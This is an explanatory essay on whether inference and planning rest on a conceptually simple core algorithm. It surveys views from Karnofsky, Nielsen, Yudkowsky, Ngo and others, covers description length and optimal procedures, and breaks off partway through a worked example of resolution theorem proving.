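# Are inference and planning, the core processes of intelligence, conceptually simple?

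## The question, and who has answered it which way

Most accounts of intelligence, human or artificial, treat inference and planning as among its central processes. Inference means deriving new conclusions from facts or evidence already held. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether the best general methods for inference and planning are conceptually simple, or whether intelligence is a large collection of different mechanisms that can't be described briefly.

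A traveller reaches a railway station knowing that the last train leaves at 23:10, and the station clock shows 23:25. She infers that she has missed it, although nobody has told her so. She then plans another way home. A night bus leaves from the market square, but its driver sells no tickets, and the only ticket machine is in the station hall. So she buys a ticket before walking to the square and boarding the bus, because if she went to the square first, she would have no ticket.

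An algorithm is a finite list of instructions exact enough for a person or a machine to carry out without judgement. A state is one complete situation in the problem. In this example, it consists of where the traveller is, what time it is and whether she holds a ticket. Actions turn one state into another. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that she wants to reach. Search means examining possible sequences of actions, or chains of reasoning, until one reaches the goal.

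The timetable, the map of the town and the rule about tickets are knowledge, meaning the particular facts, models and learned shortcuts that a method draws on. The core procedure is the method itself, which the traveller would keep if she moved to a city with different timetables and streets. The dispute is about the core procedure, and hardly anyone thinks that everything a competent adult knows would fit on a page.

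One simple planning procedure is to list every possible sequence of actions, shortest first, and stop at the first one that reaches the goal. This works for a plan of three steps, but a plan of fifty steps with ten options at each has more possible sequences than any computer could examine in the lifetime of the universe. The question is therefore whether the best procedures, which reach good conclusions and good plans with limited time and memory, are also simple. On the simple-core view, a few general principles account for efficient inference and planning, whereas on the many-mechanisms view, efficiency takes many special-purpose methods. People have argued over this under names such as "one algorithm" and "simple core algorithm". Several claims tend to go together under those names, though someone can accept one and reject another. Issa Rice's wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*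 lists the claims that intelligence has a short description, that people could understand its core function, and that progress towards it comes in a few large steps.

### Functions and algorithms

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes intellectual functions from underlying algorithms. He wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Intellectual functions are activities as people ordinarily describe them, such as studying physics or writing a memo. Underlying algorithms are the specific mechanical operations on raw data that perform those functions. Counting the things people can do doesn't settle whether the core processes of intelligence are simple, because it counts functions rather than algorithms.

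Many of the people Karnofsky had spoken with assumed that each function needs its own algorithm. To build a machine that does science, engineers might then need one algorithm and training procedure for reading the existing literature, a fundamentally different one for spotting an important question, and others for designing experiments, handling objects and writing up the results. Other people had the opposite intuition, that the brain might reuse a small set of algorithms, with small modifications, to produce many different predictive models that look from the outside like quite separate abilities.

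Once we distinguish functions from the algorithms that carry them out, a long list of human abilities is no longer evidence for the many-mechanisms view, because one algorithm can serve many purposes. A shopkeeper and an astronomer can use the same method of long division. But one word can also cover several unrelated procedures. "Inference" and "planning" are names of functions, and having a single name for each doesn't show how many algorithms carry it out.

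Karnofsky judged that neuroscience and AI research were at the time "highly compatible with both possibilities", and with a range of positions in between. Much of the past progress in AI had come from relatively specialised approaches, which fits the many-mechanisms view. More recent evidence from deep learning leaned towards simplicity. Deep learning is a way of fitting neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers) to data. In 2015 one such system reached human-like performance on many Atari video games without any tuning for individual games. Karnofsky called deep learning a conceptually simple approach that worked across domains, but added that it needs complex computations and generates complex models.

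Karnofsky thought it a real possibility that deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality, would let machines outperform humans in a large number of fields. He relied mainly on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and not a representative sample. But on whether inference and planning are conceptually simple, he claimed only that nobody could yet rule out either answer, and he expected most experts to find that uncontroversial. He was describing the state of knowledge in May 2016, when the most striking results in deep learning were in recognising images and speech and in playing games.

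### Nielsen's case for acting as if

Michael Nielsen put the question more bluntly in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his neural networks textbook, republished by LibreTexts. For his purposes, a computer is intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking ability, so he treated his title as the question of whether a simple algorithm could think along essentially the same lines as the human brain. He allowed that other forms of intelligence may go beyond human thought without including it.

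Nielsen used the history of science to challenge an intuition he thought widespread, that human thought is too varied and flexible for any simple algorithm to produce. Stars move across the sky in a regular way, while comets appear suddenly, streak past and vanish. In the sixteenth century, it would have seemed foolish to expect a simple set of principles to explain all these motions. In the seventeenth, Newton's theory of gravitation explained them, along with the tides and the flight of projectiles. Mendeleev's periodic table brought order to the many chemical substances, and a few rules from quantum mechanics explain the table. Natural selection accounts for the diversity of living things.

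Nielsen's examples show that a phenomenon can look hopelessly complicated and still have a simple explanation. They show little more than that, because he picked them from the successes and left out phenomena that remained complicated after long study. The examples also differ in a way that matters for intelligence. Newton's law lets us calculate the planets' future paths from their masses, positions and speeds. Natural selection explains how wolves and orchids came to exist, but nobody can derive either one from it. If intelligence is more like the evolution of species, a short principle might explain why minds work, but every actual mind would still be complicated and have its own particular mechanisms.

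Nielsen knew that the history was not enough, so he also considered evidence from the brain, including an estimate of the genetic information that separates human brains from those of chimpanzees. He then turned to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's contrary argument that the power of intelligence lies in its diversity. He found none of it decisive, but described his own "prejudice" as being in favour of a simple algorithm.

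Nielsen did not, however, accept the claim in its most optimistic form. He did not believe that anyone would ever find a really short program for artificial intelligence, by which he meant one of up to a thousand lines of Python, C or Lisp. Nor did he expect anyone to find an easily described neural network that would do the job. His doubt was about what people will find, and a short program could exist without anyone ever finding it. He also did not say whether training data and learned numbers would count against the thousand lines. A short program can train a network on a large amount of data, and the finished network may contain billions of learned numbers.

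Nielsen recommended acting as though such a program existed. He argued that optimists have the courage to try new things and will discover more than pessimists, even if they don't find what they hoped for, and that people who look for the very short program may one day understand enough to write a longer one that works. He closed with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who sat silent through an unruly debate between AI enthusiasts and sceptics in the 1980s. When asked for his opinion, Schwartz said that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen thought this was the perfect answer, because he believed that the key to AI is simple, powerful ideas but that it will take a great many of them. That puts him somewhere between the two views, since a hundred simple ideas do not obviously add up to a simple theory.

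Nielsen's argument for pursuing the claim would be just as good if the claim were false, and he himself doubts its strongest form. The argument does assume that searching for simple principles tends to produce useful results along the way. Nielsen gives no evidence for this, and at least one writer on AI had already concluded the opposite from the field's history.

### Yudkowsky, early and late

That writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has argued on both sides. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he argued that intelligence is the complex expression of "a complex set of principles", rather than of a simple one. He described the mind as a system of many interdependent subsystems, each with its own internal job, and compared them to organs.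 The heart supplies oxygen to the body rather than helping with hunting in particular, and removing it stops the whole system from functioning instead of making a person a slightly worse hunter. His account of the mind had five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), each of which he thought necessary.

Yudkowsky called the opposite hope "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering a hidden layer and explaining how it behaves. In AI, he argued, the bottom layer is already known to be ones and zeroes, and the work lies in building something out of them. Nobody can learn how to build a bicycle from quantum electrodynamics. He saw neural networks and evolutionary computation as generic tools that people could apply to many problems given enough computing power, but he insisted that this did not make them general.

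Yudkowsky also thought that physics envy had done real damage, which directly contradicts Nielsen's premise. In his view, researchers treated each new method as a candidate for the single essence of intelligence, tested it, and discarded it when it couldn't do everything. His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own heuristics (rules of thumb for steering a search). Yudkowsky considered its results significant, but later projects hardly reused its design, as if it had been a refuted hypothesis rather than a useful part.

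Much of this case relies on an argument about evolution. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who said that natural selection has no particular tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. That is a good reason to expect the human brain to be complicated, but a weaker reason to expect that every efficient reasoner must be. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote that evolution often finds good ways but rarely the best ones.

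Fifteen years later, he drew lessons from the simplicity of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. His reaction appears in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He wrote that other groups had not built the same thing because they lacked either specialised hardware or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability, which he attributed to researchers improving and simplifying the architecture. But Go is a single game with fixed rules, so a simple program that masters it may not lead to a simple theory of thought.

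MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in June 2022, makes the general claim. It says that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists at all, instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. Yudkowsky's evidence is that humans have walked on the Moon, although natural selection never rewarded any ancestor for spaceflight. He also describes how a learning system might acquire such a core. Questions of inference, like "What is the environment really like?" and "How do I find out?", and of planning, like "Which of my actions would bring about a given result?", have something like a single answer, or a single cluster of answers. When a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects whatever produced them. Training on many separate problems therefore pushes very different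 systems towards the same core. He compares this to arithmetic, where a system trained on enough sums ends up with machinery that reflects what all sums have in common.

This is an argument for convergence, which is not quite the same as simplicity. Two strong chess programs of different design will agree on many moves, but that doesn't mean some short rule generates those moves. We also can't infer the number of principles behind human achievement from its breadth. *General intelligence*, a reference page from the website Arbital, identifies that breadth, across domains for which humans have no instincts, as what any theory must explain. In a passage that Issa Rice's wiki reproduces, the page attributes it to some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, but leaves open how many of these there are.

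Yudkowsky's view changed less between 2002 and 2022 than the two slogans suggest. He still speaks of complicated machines in the later text, and in the early one he already described human intelligence as the ability to reason backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would produce it. But he gave up the idea that looking for one principle behind such machines is a mistake borrowed from physics. The later Yudkowsky thinks that the principle exists and explains why the machines work, a stance close to the one that the researcher Richard Ngo has labelled "realism about rationality". It is harder to establish why he changed his mind, though the success of simplified learning systems is a plausible cause, given how he wrote about AlphaGo Zero. The two texts may not conflict on how hard minds are to build, because a simple principle could explain why minds work even if building one is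 very hard, much as natural selection is a simple explanation for an animal as complicated as the wolf.

### What depends on the answer

If the same few procedures underlie physics, memo-writing and the journey home, then improving one of them improves many abilities at once, whereas on the many-mechanisms view each ability needs its own advance. Karnofsky warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a small number of conceptual breakthroughs with very general applications could make AI improve so quickly and unexpectedly that society has trouble preparing. The claim that simplicity leads to sudden progress needs a separate argument, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps in one, and if the technology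 is also valuable, each step will be large. AI Impacts found this argument weak because people have invented many simple things before, yet large jumps in technological progress are rare. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these matters with Yudkowsky, likewise thought that most innovation consists of many small gains. Researchers may even have the simple procedure already, in deep learning, and mostly need enough hardware to run it. In that case, AI Impacts noted, one would ordinarily expect continuous progress.

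## What "conceptually simple" means and what could show it

Michael Nielsen measured simplicity in lines of code, Yudkowsky, in his later work, looked for a single core of principles, and AI Impacts counted the steps people need to invent a technology. A method can be simple by one of these standards and very complex by another, so whether inference and planning are simple depends on which standard we use.

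### Five meanings and four cases

A procedure can be simple in the sense that it fits in a short program, that a few principles explain why it works, that it needs little time and memory to run, or that it is easy to discover. A learning rule can be simple even when what it produces after enough experience is very complicated.

Exhaustive search in chess is simple in most of these ways. The program follows every legal move, every reply and so on until each game ends, then works backward to find the move that guarantees the best result. The program fits on a page, rests on one idea, and takes no great insight to invent. But with about thirty legal moves in each position and eighty moves in a game, there are about 10^118 lines of play to examine. The vision researcher David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that exhaustive search can solve chess in principle, but thought the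 real interest lay in the pieces of computation people actually apply to the game.

Many algorithms have a milder form of the same weakness. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how their computing needs grow with the size of the problem, often so fast that a problem a few times larger becomes intractable. The essay still rejects the conclusion that AI must therefore be weak, because that argument leaves out constant factors, extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Whether a method's computing needs are manageable depends on the problems people want to solve with it as well as on how fast those needs grow.

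Natural selection takes few words to explain. Organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variations lead to more surviving offspring than others. A programmer can simulate it with a short loop. In nature, it took billions of years and produced organisms as complicated as anything we know. People didn't discover the principle until the nineteenth century.

A lookup table stores an answer for every question someone might ask. Consulting it is quick, and the instruction "find the entry" is short, but the table itself may be enormous. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) gives the Manhattan phone book as an example of a subject without a simple theory, because no simple edit to the first half would produce the many thousands of numbers in the second half.

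*Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 essay, observes that the algorithms for training and running a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, are inelegant but not very complicated. The networks themselves become very complicated as they learn. A reader of the essay illustrated why with the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote this fact and all similar ones into the source code, the code would be extremely complicated, because the world is. To leave such facts out, they would have to write a learning algorithm that finds them, which could be short.

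| Case | Short program? | Few principles? | Cheap to run? | Easy to discover? | Simple rule, complex product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive chess search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, it learns nothing |
| Natural selection | Yes, as a simulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lookup table with arbitrary entries | No | No | Quick to consult, but large | Easy idea, but someone must find every entry | No |
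| Trained network | Short training code, long list of learned numbers | Disputed | Much cheaper to use than to train | Only through training | Yes |

"Few principles" is the hardest of these meanings to define, and Marr offered one way to do it. He separated the theory of what a process computes, and why, from the algorithms that carry it out. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one theory and several algorithms, and someone can invent a faster algorithm without adding to the theory. Marr called a clean theory like this Type 1. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes act at once and their interaction has no simpler description than itself. His example was protein folding, in which a long molecular chain settles into a shape under many influences. Only a few influences matter at each moment, but those few are decisive, so any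 simplified theory will leave out something crucial. Trained networks such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 now predict many protein shapes accurately, so a system can succeed on a Type 2 problem before anyone has a short theory of it.

Marr thought that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two types. He suspected that English grammar might be Type 2, a set of wired-in conventions for turning thoughts into a sequence of words. But he reported that many people in the field expected at least one important principle about organising knowledge, and probably several, to be central to intelligence.

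### Description length and the choice of language

Description length puts a number on shortness. Choose a programming language U. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : program p, run in U, prints x }

A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints it. Nearly all strings of a million coin tosses have no program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2^1,000,000 such strings but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

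K_U(x) depends on the language U. If V is another general-purpose language, then K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c is the length of a program in U that interprets programs written in V, and is the same for every x. This is the invariance theorem, and for an object of a billion bits it makes the choice of language almost irrelevant. But for a procedure that might fit on one page, c can be larger than the length we want to measure. If a language had a built-in command called "plan" that ran ten thousand lines of someone else's code, the traveller at the railway station could find her way home with a one-line program. What fits within Nielsen's limit of a thousand lines of Python, C or Lisp therefore depends partly on those languages and the libraries that come with them.

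Bennett (2025) takes this dependence much further in *How to Build Conscious Machines*. He argues that simplicity is a property of a model's form, whereas generalisation, or doing well on new cases, is a property of what the model does. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so any link between simplicity and generalisation depends on the interpreter. He offers a proof that all policies can take equally simple forms. In his experiments, systems that selected the weakest constraints on possible worlds generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of systems that selected the simplest forms.

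Bennett accepts that simple models generalise well in practice. He explains this by saying that a physical system can use only a finite set of forms, and that processes which favour generalisation, such as natural selection, end up giving simple forms to weak constraints. If he is right, a short description is a by-product of a good procedure, not the reason it is good. We can still compare description lengths if we choose an ordinary programming language in advance, include its libraries in the count, and ignore differences no larger than the length of an interpreter.

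Description length has two further limitations. No general method can find the shortest program for every object, so a short program proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one proves very little. The definition also leaves out running time. A table of the best move in every chess position would be too large for any computer to store, yet its description length is small, because a short program could eventually print it by exhaustive search. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so its training program and a starting value for its random choices would in principle reproduce all of its learned numbers. The finished network therefore has a short description, but that description doesn't help anyone understand how the network chooses a move.

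### An adequate procedure and the best one

We can account for running time by limiting the number of steps. Let L(s, t) be the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on some broad set of problems while using at most t steps on each. Raising s or lowering t can only eliminate candidate programs, so L never falls.

The weak claim is that some simple general procedure exists, meaning that L is small when t is unlimited. This is almost certainly true. Salamon and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms predict any data source at least as well as every computable method, given infinite computing power and, in the limit, infinite data. Such algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python. The strong claim is that L is still small for a realistic t and for the highest score that any program can reach within that limit. The strong claim implies the weak one, but not the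 reverse.

An algorithm can be short, general and close to optimal by one mathematical standard, yet useless in practice. Marcus Hutter published an example in 2002. For any problem in a given class, his algorithm searches for a nearly optimal algorithm and runs it. The total running time is at most five times the shortest bound provable in a fixed proof system, plus a constant that depends on the class. The factor of five would hardly matter in practice, but the constant is impractically large. Salamon and colleagues concluded that we can't tell from results of this kind whether similarly general algorithms can run on realistic hardware, or whether the ones that did would be simple.

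Matrix multiplication is a more everyday example. The schoolbook method needs about n^3 multiplications to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each. For tables with two rows, that means eight multiplications. A cleverer method needs only seven, and applying it repeatedly to larger tables brings the total down to about n^2.8. Other methods get to about n^2.4 but are far more complicated. A participant in an online debate about theories of rationality summed up the pattern by saying that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better.

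Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning, replied by comparing intelligence to matrix multiplication. Mathematicians may be able to reach the best possible exponent in the running time with an algorithm they understand, or the algorithms may grow longer without limit as the exponent approaches its lowest value. She thought intelligence could be like either case, and that in the second, evolution's enormous search would be hard for engineers to match. She also noted that the plain n^3 method is good enough for most practical purposes. On her account, a theory could explain how performance depends on program length and computing time even if no short program gives the best performance.

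Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some specially constructed problems have no best program, because for every program that solves one of them, there is another that is much faster. A comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* outlines how this can happen when the task is to simulate a list of programs, spending vastly more time on the earlier ones. Storing the results for the first few programs in a table speeds up the task, and storing more results speeds it up further. Each improvement adds entries that no general method could have computed, so the faster programs contain more and more raw data. These problems are artificial, and we can't assume that inference or planning behaves like them, but they do refute the general assumption that a best procedure must exist and be tidy.

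The essay takes a position between the two views, and describes its case as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. It proposes that a simple "kernel" is enough to start with, and that intelligent algorithms tend to become very complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. On this picture, the simple-core view would be right at the start, when the program is fairly short. The program then learns and changes itself until it looks like noise to anyone reading it, at which point the many-mechanisms view would be right.

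### Momentum, fitness and the coast of Africa

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. It refers to a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. A complete formula would have to describe an animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings, because its fitness depends on all of them, so Ngo didn't attribute the lack of a simple equation to a lack of effort.

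Ngo refused to count brute-force schemes such as AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, as simple theories of intelligence. He excluded AIXI for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics are short and govern everything in a bird's body, but nobody could use them alone to work out why it migrates. The restriction seems fair, because without it exhaustive search would settle the dispute in favour of the simple-core view, and we would learn nothing about how anyone thinks with limited computation.

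He himself was sceptical mainly because intelligence in humans and animals is messy, and so are neural networks, its closest replica so far. He acknowledged that people cope with many domains for which they didn't evolve, and that this supports the realist. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to express as an equation.

Kosoy objected that biologists do study fitness mathematically, defining it as an expected number of descendants and modeling how evolution proceeds in different environments. Particular organisms are complicated because each is one arbitrary point in a huge space of possible organisms. Similarly, we can expect a fairly simple theory of planets to tell us which continents are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence should describe the space of possible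 minds, so the messiness of one human brain is no argument against such a theory.

This reply works well against anyone who infers from messy brains that there is no general theory, but less well as an argument that such a theory would be useful. Ngo answered that someone could just as easily define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, which would give a way to measure it but no model of how it works. We might learn from an abstract theory of evolution that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but we wouldn't learn how to build a better bird. Kosoy thought cars and encryption were fairer comparisons, because engineers design both from scratch and rely on theory to keep them from failing.

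Kosoy also argued that rationality must have a simple theory because we use it to find the correct physics, which makes it more fundamental than physics. This argument is much less convincing, because a tool for finding simple theories may itself be complicated. As Ngo pointed out, mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complex than the game.

Others doubted that the choice between momentum and fitness mattered so much. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, thought rationality was more like fitness but still worth theorizing about, just as evolution is worth understanding even though biologists have no formula for the fitness of a particular animal. In the wiki's reconstruction, Rohin Shah held that an imprecise theory can guide whatever is built directly on it, but not things two or more levels up, and that real AI systems would be at least that far removed from any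 theory of rationality. *Something like realism about rationality* concludes that Ngo may doubt that a neat theory exists, whereas Shah mainly doubts that it would help.

Ngo later divided his original claim into two hypotheses. The first, which he called the intelligibility of intelligence, concerns how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will be. The second, which kept the name "realism about rationality", concerns whether perfect intelligence is a well-defined limit. Someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second. Similarly, engineers would still know a great deal about making engines efficient if the phrase "perfect engine" had no meaning.

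*We are confused about agency*, another online essay, compares agency to life. Most living things carry genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits all of them, but they use many different mechanisms. The essay predicts that agency likewise involves common problems, similar solutions and certain hard limits. If so, agency would have some short general laws but no short general procedure.

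### One intelligence or many

Several of these disagreements are about whether a theory of intelligence has a single thing to describe. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is the same computational process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that we can understand each only in its own setting, and that a universal ranking is impossible or meaningless.

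They illustrate the dispute with desert ants. An ant crossing featureless ground tracks the distances and directions it has travelled and computes a straight route home. This strategy would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the optimal strategy depends on the setting. Realists reply that ants and humans both approximate a solution to one abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the scientist's mind, and that ants merely follow chemical gradients that happened to work. The claim about chemical gradients is weak, because an ant that sums distances and directions is doing more than following a scent. The realist reply also has a gap. Two solutions to the same abstract problem may have nothing else in common, in which case describing the problem does not tell us how to solve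 it.

Oldenburg and colleagues also note a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They allow for positions in between, such as believing in one universal process while testing systems separately in each domain because no universal measure is practical yet.

Their main claim is that these commitments, which researchers rarely state, determine how people interpret the same results. Their example is scaling laws, the regular improvement of networks as developers add parameters and training data. A realist sees smooth improvement on many tasks as a sign of convergence on a universal algorithm, while a pluralist concludes that developers have become good at optimising for tests of their own design. This is plausible, but the texts they choose don't illustrate it well. They contrast a 2023 study of GPT-4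 by Bubeck and colleagues with a 2021 essay by Melanie Mitchell, written two years before GPT-4 came out, so the two sides weren't looking at the same system.

Realism and pluralism differ over how many processes there are, not how long each one takes to describe. Ten unrelated processes might each fit on a page even if a single universal process needed a million lines of code. Realism as Oldenburg and colleagues define it also includes the claim that an optimal algorithm exists, which goes beyond the claim that a simple and adequate procedure exists. So someone can hold the simple-core view about adequate procedures and still be a pluralist about the best ones.

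### What could count as evidence

Salamon and colleagues tried to make the question empirical. They define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, rather than being a conglomerate of special-case solutions. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, is at one end of their scale. He guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". The other end is the image of the mind as a Swiss army knife. The 100-line learners can't settle the question because the definition is about efficient algorithms.

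They began with theory. Computers with fairly simple, general-purpose designs are useful for a great many tasks, and efficient hardware is part of what an AI needs, so they counted the success of such hardware in favour of intelligibility. The theory of universal computing machines explains that success only in part, because it ignores differences in memory, time and code length, which can be large. The success is modest evidence at best, since both sides already agree that one machine can run many different programs.

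Salamon and colleagues also considered the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. With limited data, a learning algorithm has to make guesses that are right in some possible worlds and wrong in others, so one algorithm is better than another only if its guesses suit the world it is in. If some general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share regularities that it can exploit. The answer to our question therefore depends partly on what the world is like. Salamon and colleagues also described a limit suggested by Blum's work and Stephen Wolfram's similar ideas. There may be physical processes that nobody can predict faster than by letting them run, in which case no finite intelligence could gain insight into every system, whether its methods were simple or complicated.

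For empirical evidence, they asked how much engineering effort each known example of intelligence took, and how far that effort relied on simple, general methods. They started with animal evolution. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution might produce a cleverer animal by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design. If it isn't, each gain would need new special-case tricks. They cited studies that found correlations between brain size and intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, and counted these in favour of intelligibility. The simple-core view predicts these correlations, but they could also arise because a bigger brain stores more knowledge or has room for more special-purpose circuits.

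Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), corvids (the crow family), parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was something like a flatworm, so Salamon and colleagues inferred that complex learning is relatively easy to evolve from such a starting point. This is weaker evidence that complex learning can be described briefly, because evolution can reach the same ability by different and equally intricate routes. Citing Robin Hanson's work, they also cautioned that nervous systems themselves may have required a coincidence so unlikely that it doesn't happen on most planets with life. We would find that coincidence in our own past however unlikely it was, because without it we wouldn't exist to observe it.

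Other evidence was mixed. People are very good at tasks their ancestors faced, such as seeing and navigating, and often struggle with long mental arithmetic. They seem to think abstractly by adapting older abilities such as visual imagery. Salamon and colleagues took this to mean that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking, but also that many specific abilities together can approximate general intelligence. Human culture has gained a great deal both from general innovations, such as the scientific method and market economics, and from slowly accumulated special techniques, such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. AI had progressed both through general structures, such as networks for reasoning with probabilities, and through special tricks, among which Salamon and colleagues counted Google's PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages.

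They thought this evidence "weakly" suggested that methods for designing AI may be relatively intelligible, but called it extremely preliminary. To improve it, they recommended more research on animal intelligence, measurements of how much different cultural innovations help, and work on practical approximations to the universal learning algorithms.

Marr pointed out that a clean theory of a problem is a secure result, but a large, clumsy program that works doesn't rule out a simple theory. The theory may be buried under the many small decisions that any concrete program requires. Messy successes are therefore weak evidence for the many-mechanisms view. Simple successes would be stronger evidence for the simple-core view if not for two distortions.

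Researchers try short methods first, and so find them first, because these are the easiest to think of, program and explain. A list of known successes will therefore contain many simple methods even if most good methods are complicated. The methods people have found may be a small and unusual part of what exists.

The other distortion arises when complexity moves somewhere that nobody counts it. It can move into data, as when the instruction "find the entry" relies on a phone book. It can move into the representation, the form in which the procedure receives a problem. Schoolbook multiplication is a short routine with Arabic numerals but an awkward one with Roman numerals, because it relies on the structure of Arabic notation. Complexity can also move into hardware. Marr mentioned that coherent optics can carry out a Fourier transform, in which case the behaviour of light performs the computation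 and there is hardly any program to measure. A fair comparison would count each method's data, representation and equipment towards its complexity, and would allow a specialised rival the same total.

An invented example shows how much the search distortion can matter. Suppose a simple method has succeeded on a hard planning problem, and the probability of such a success is 80 per cent if the simple-core view is true and 10 per cent if the many-mechanisms view is true. The success then favours the simple-core view by 8 to 1, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the simple-core view a probability of about 89 per cent.

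Suppose that researchers tried many simple methods on many problems, and that we heard only about the combinations that worked. Under the many-mechanisms view, the probability that we would hear of at least one success rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.3 to 1, and the same person should end up at about 57 per cent. Selection would probably raise the 0.8 too, but to at most 1, so the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.7 to 1. If seven successes at 1.3 to 1 were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 7.5 to 1, nearly as much as the single success gave before we allowed for selection, but successes from the same selective search are unlikely to be independent.

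## Deriving conclusions from known facts

Logical deduction is the clearest success of the simple-core view, because a single rule is enough to derive every conclusion that follows from a set of facts. *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (J. A. Robinson, 1965) presented such a rule, called resolution. It applies to first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their relations, with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Mathematicians can express nearly all of their theorems in this language.

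### One rule for logic

The procedure starts by turning every fact into a clause, a list of basic statements, at least one of which is true. "Ada is a parent of Ben" is a clause with one statement. The rule "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" becomes "x is not a parent of y, or y is not a parent of z, or x is a grandparent of z". Here x, y and z are variables, and the clause is true whatever they stand for. If a fact implies that something exists without naming it, the procedure creates a new name for it. For example, "Everyone has a mother" becomes "m(x) is the mother of x".

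Next, the procedure adds the assumption that the conclusion is false. If the facts and this assumption can't all be true together, the conclusion follows from the facts.

It then looks for two clauses that contain opposite statements, one asserting what the other denies. These statements often contain different variables, so the procedure first has to make them match, which logicians call unification. It compares the statements from left to right and stops where they first differ. If one of them has a variable there, the procedure replaces that variable with whatever the other statement has in the same place, and continues. The match fails if neither has a variable there, or if the variable occurs inside the expression that would replace it. Robinson proved that if two statements can match, this method finds the most general match, which makes the variables no more specific than it has to.

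Once two statements match, the procedure cancels them and joins what is left of the two clauses:

from A ∨ L and B ∨ ¬M, where σL = σM, derive σ(A ∨ B)

Here ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", σ is the set of replacements, and A and B are the remaining statements. The step is valid because L and M become the same statement after the replacements. If that statement is true, something in B must be true, and if it is false, something in A must be true. Robinson's full rule can also merge matching statements within one clause before cancelling, which some proofs need. The procedure stops when it derives an empty clause. An empty clause can't contain a true statement, so the procedure has found a contradiction.

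Suppose Ada is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo, and we want to prove that Ada has a grandchild. The opposite is that Ada has no grandchildren.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent(Ada, Ben) | Fact |
| 2 | Parent(Ben, Cleo) | Fact |
| 3 | ¬Parent(x, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, z) ∨ Grandparent(x, z) | Rule |
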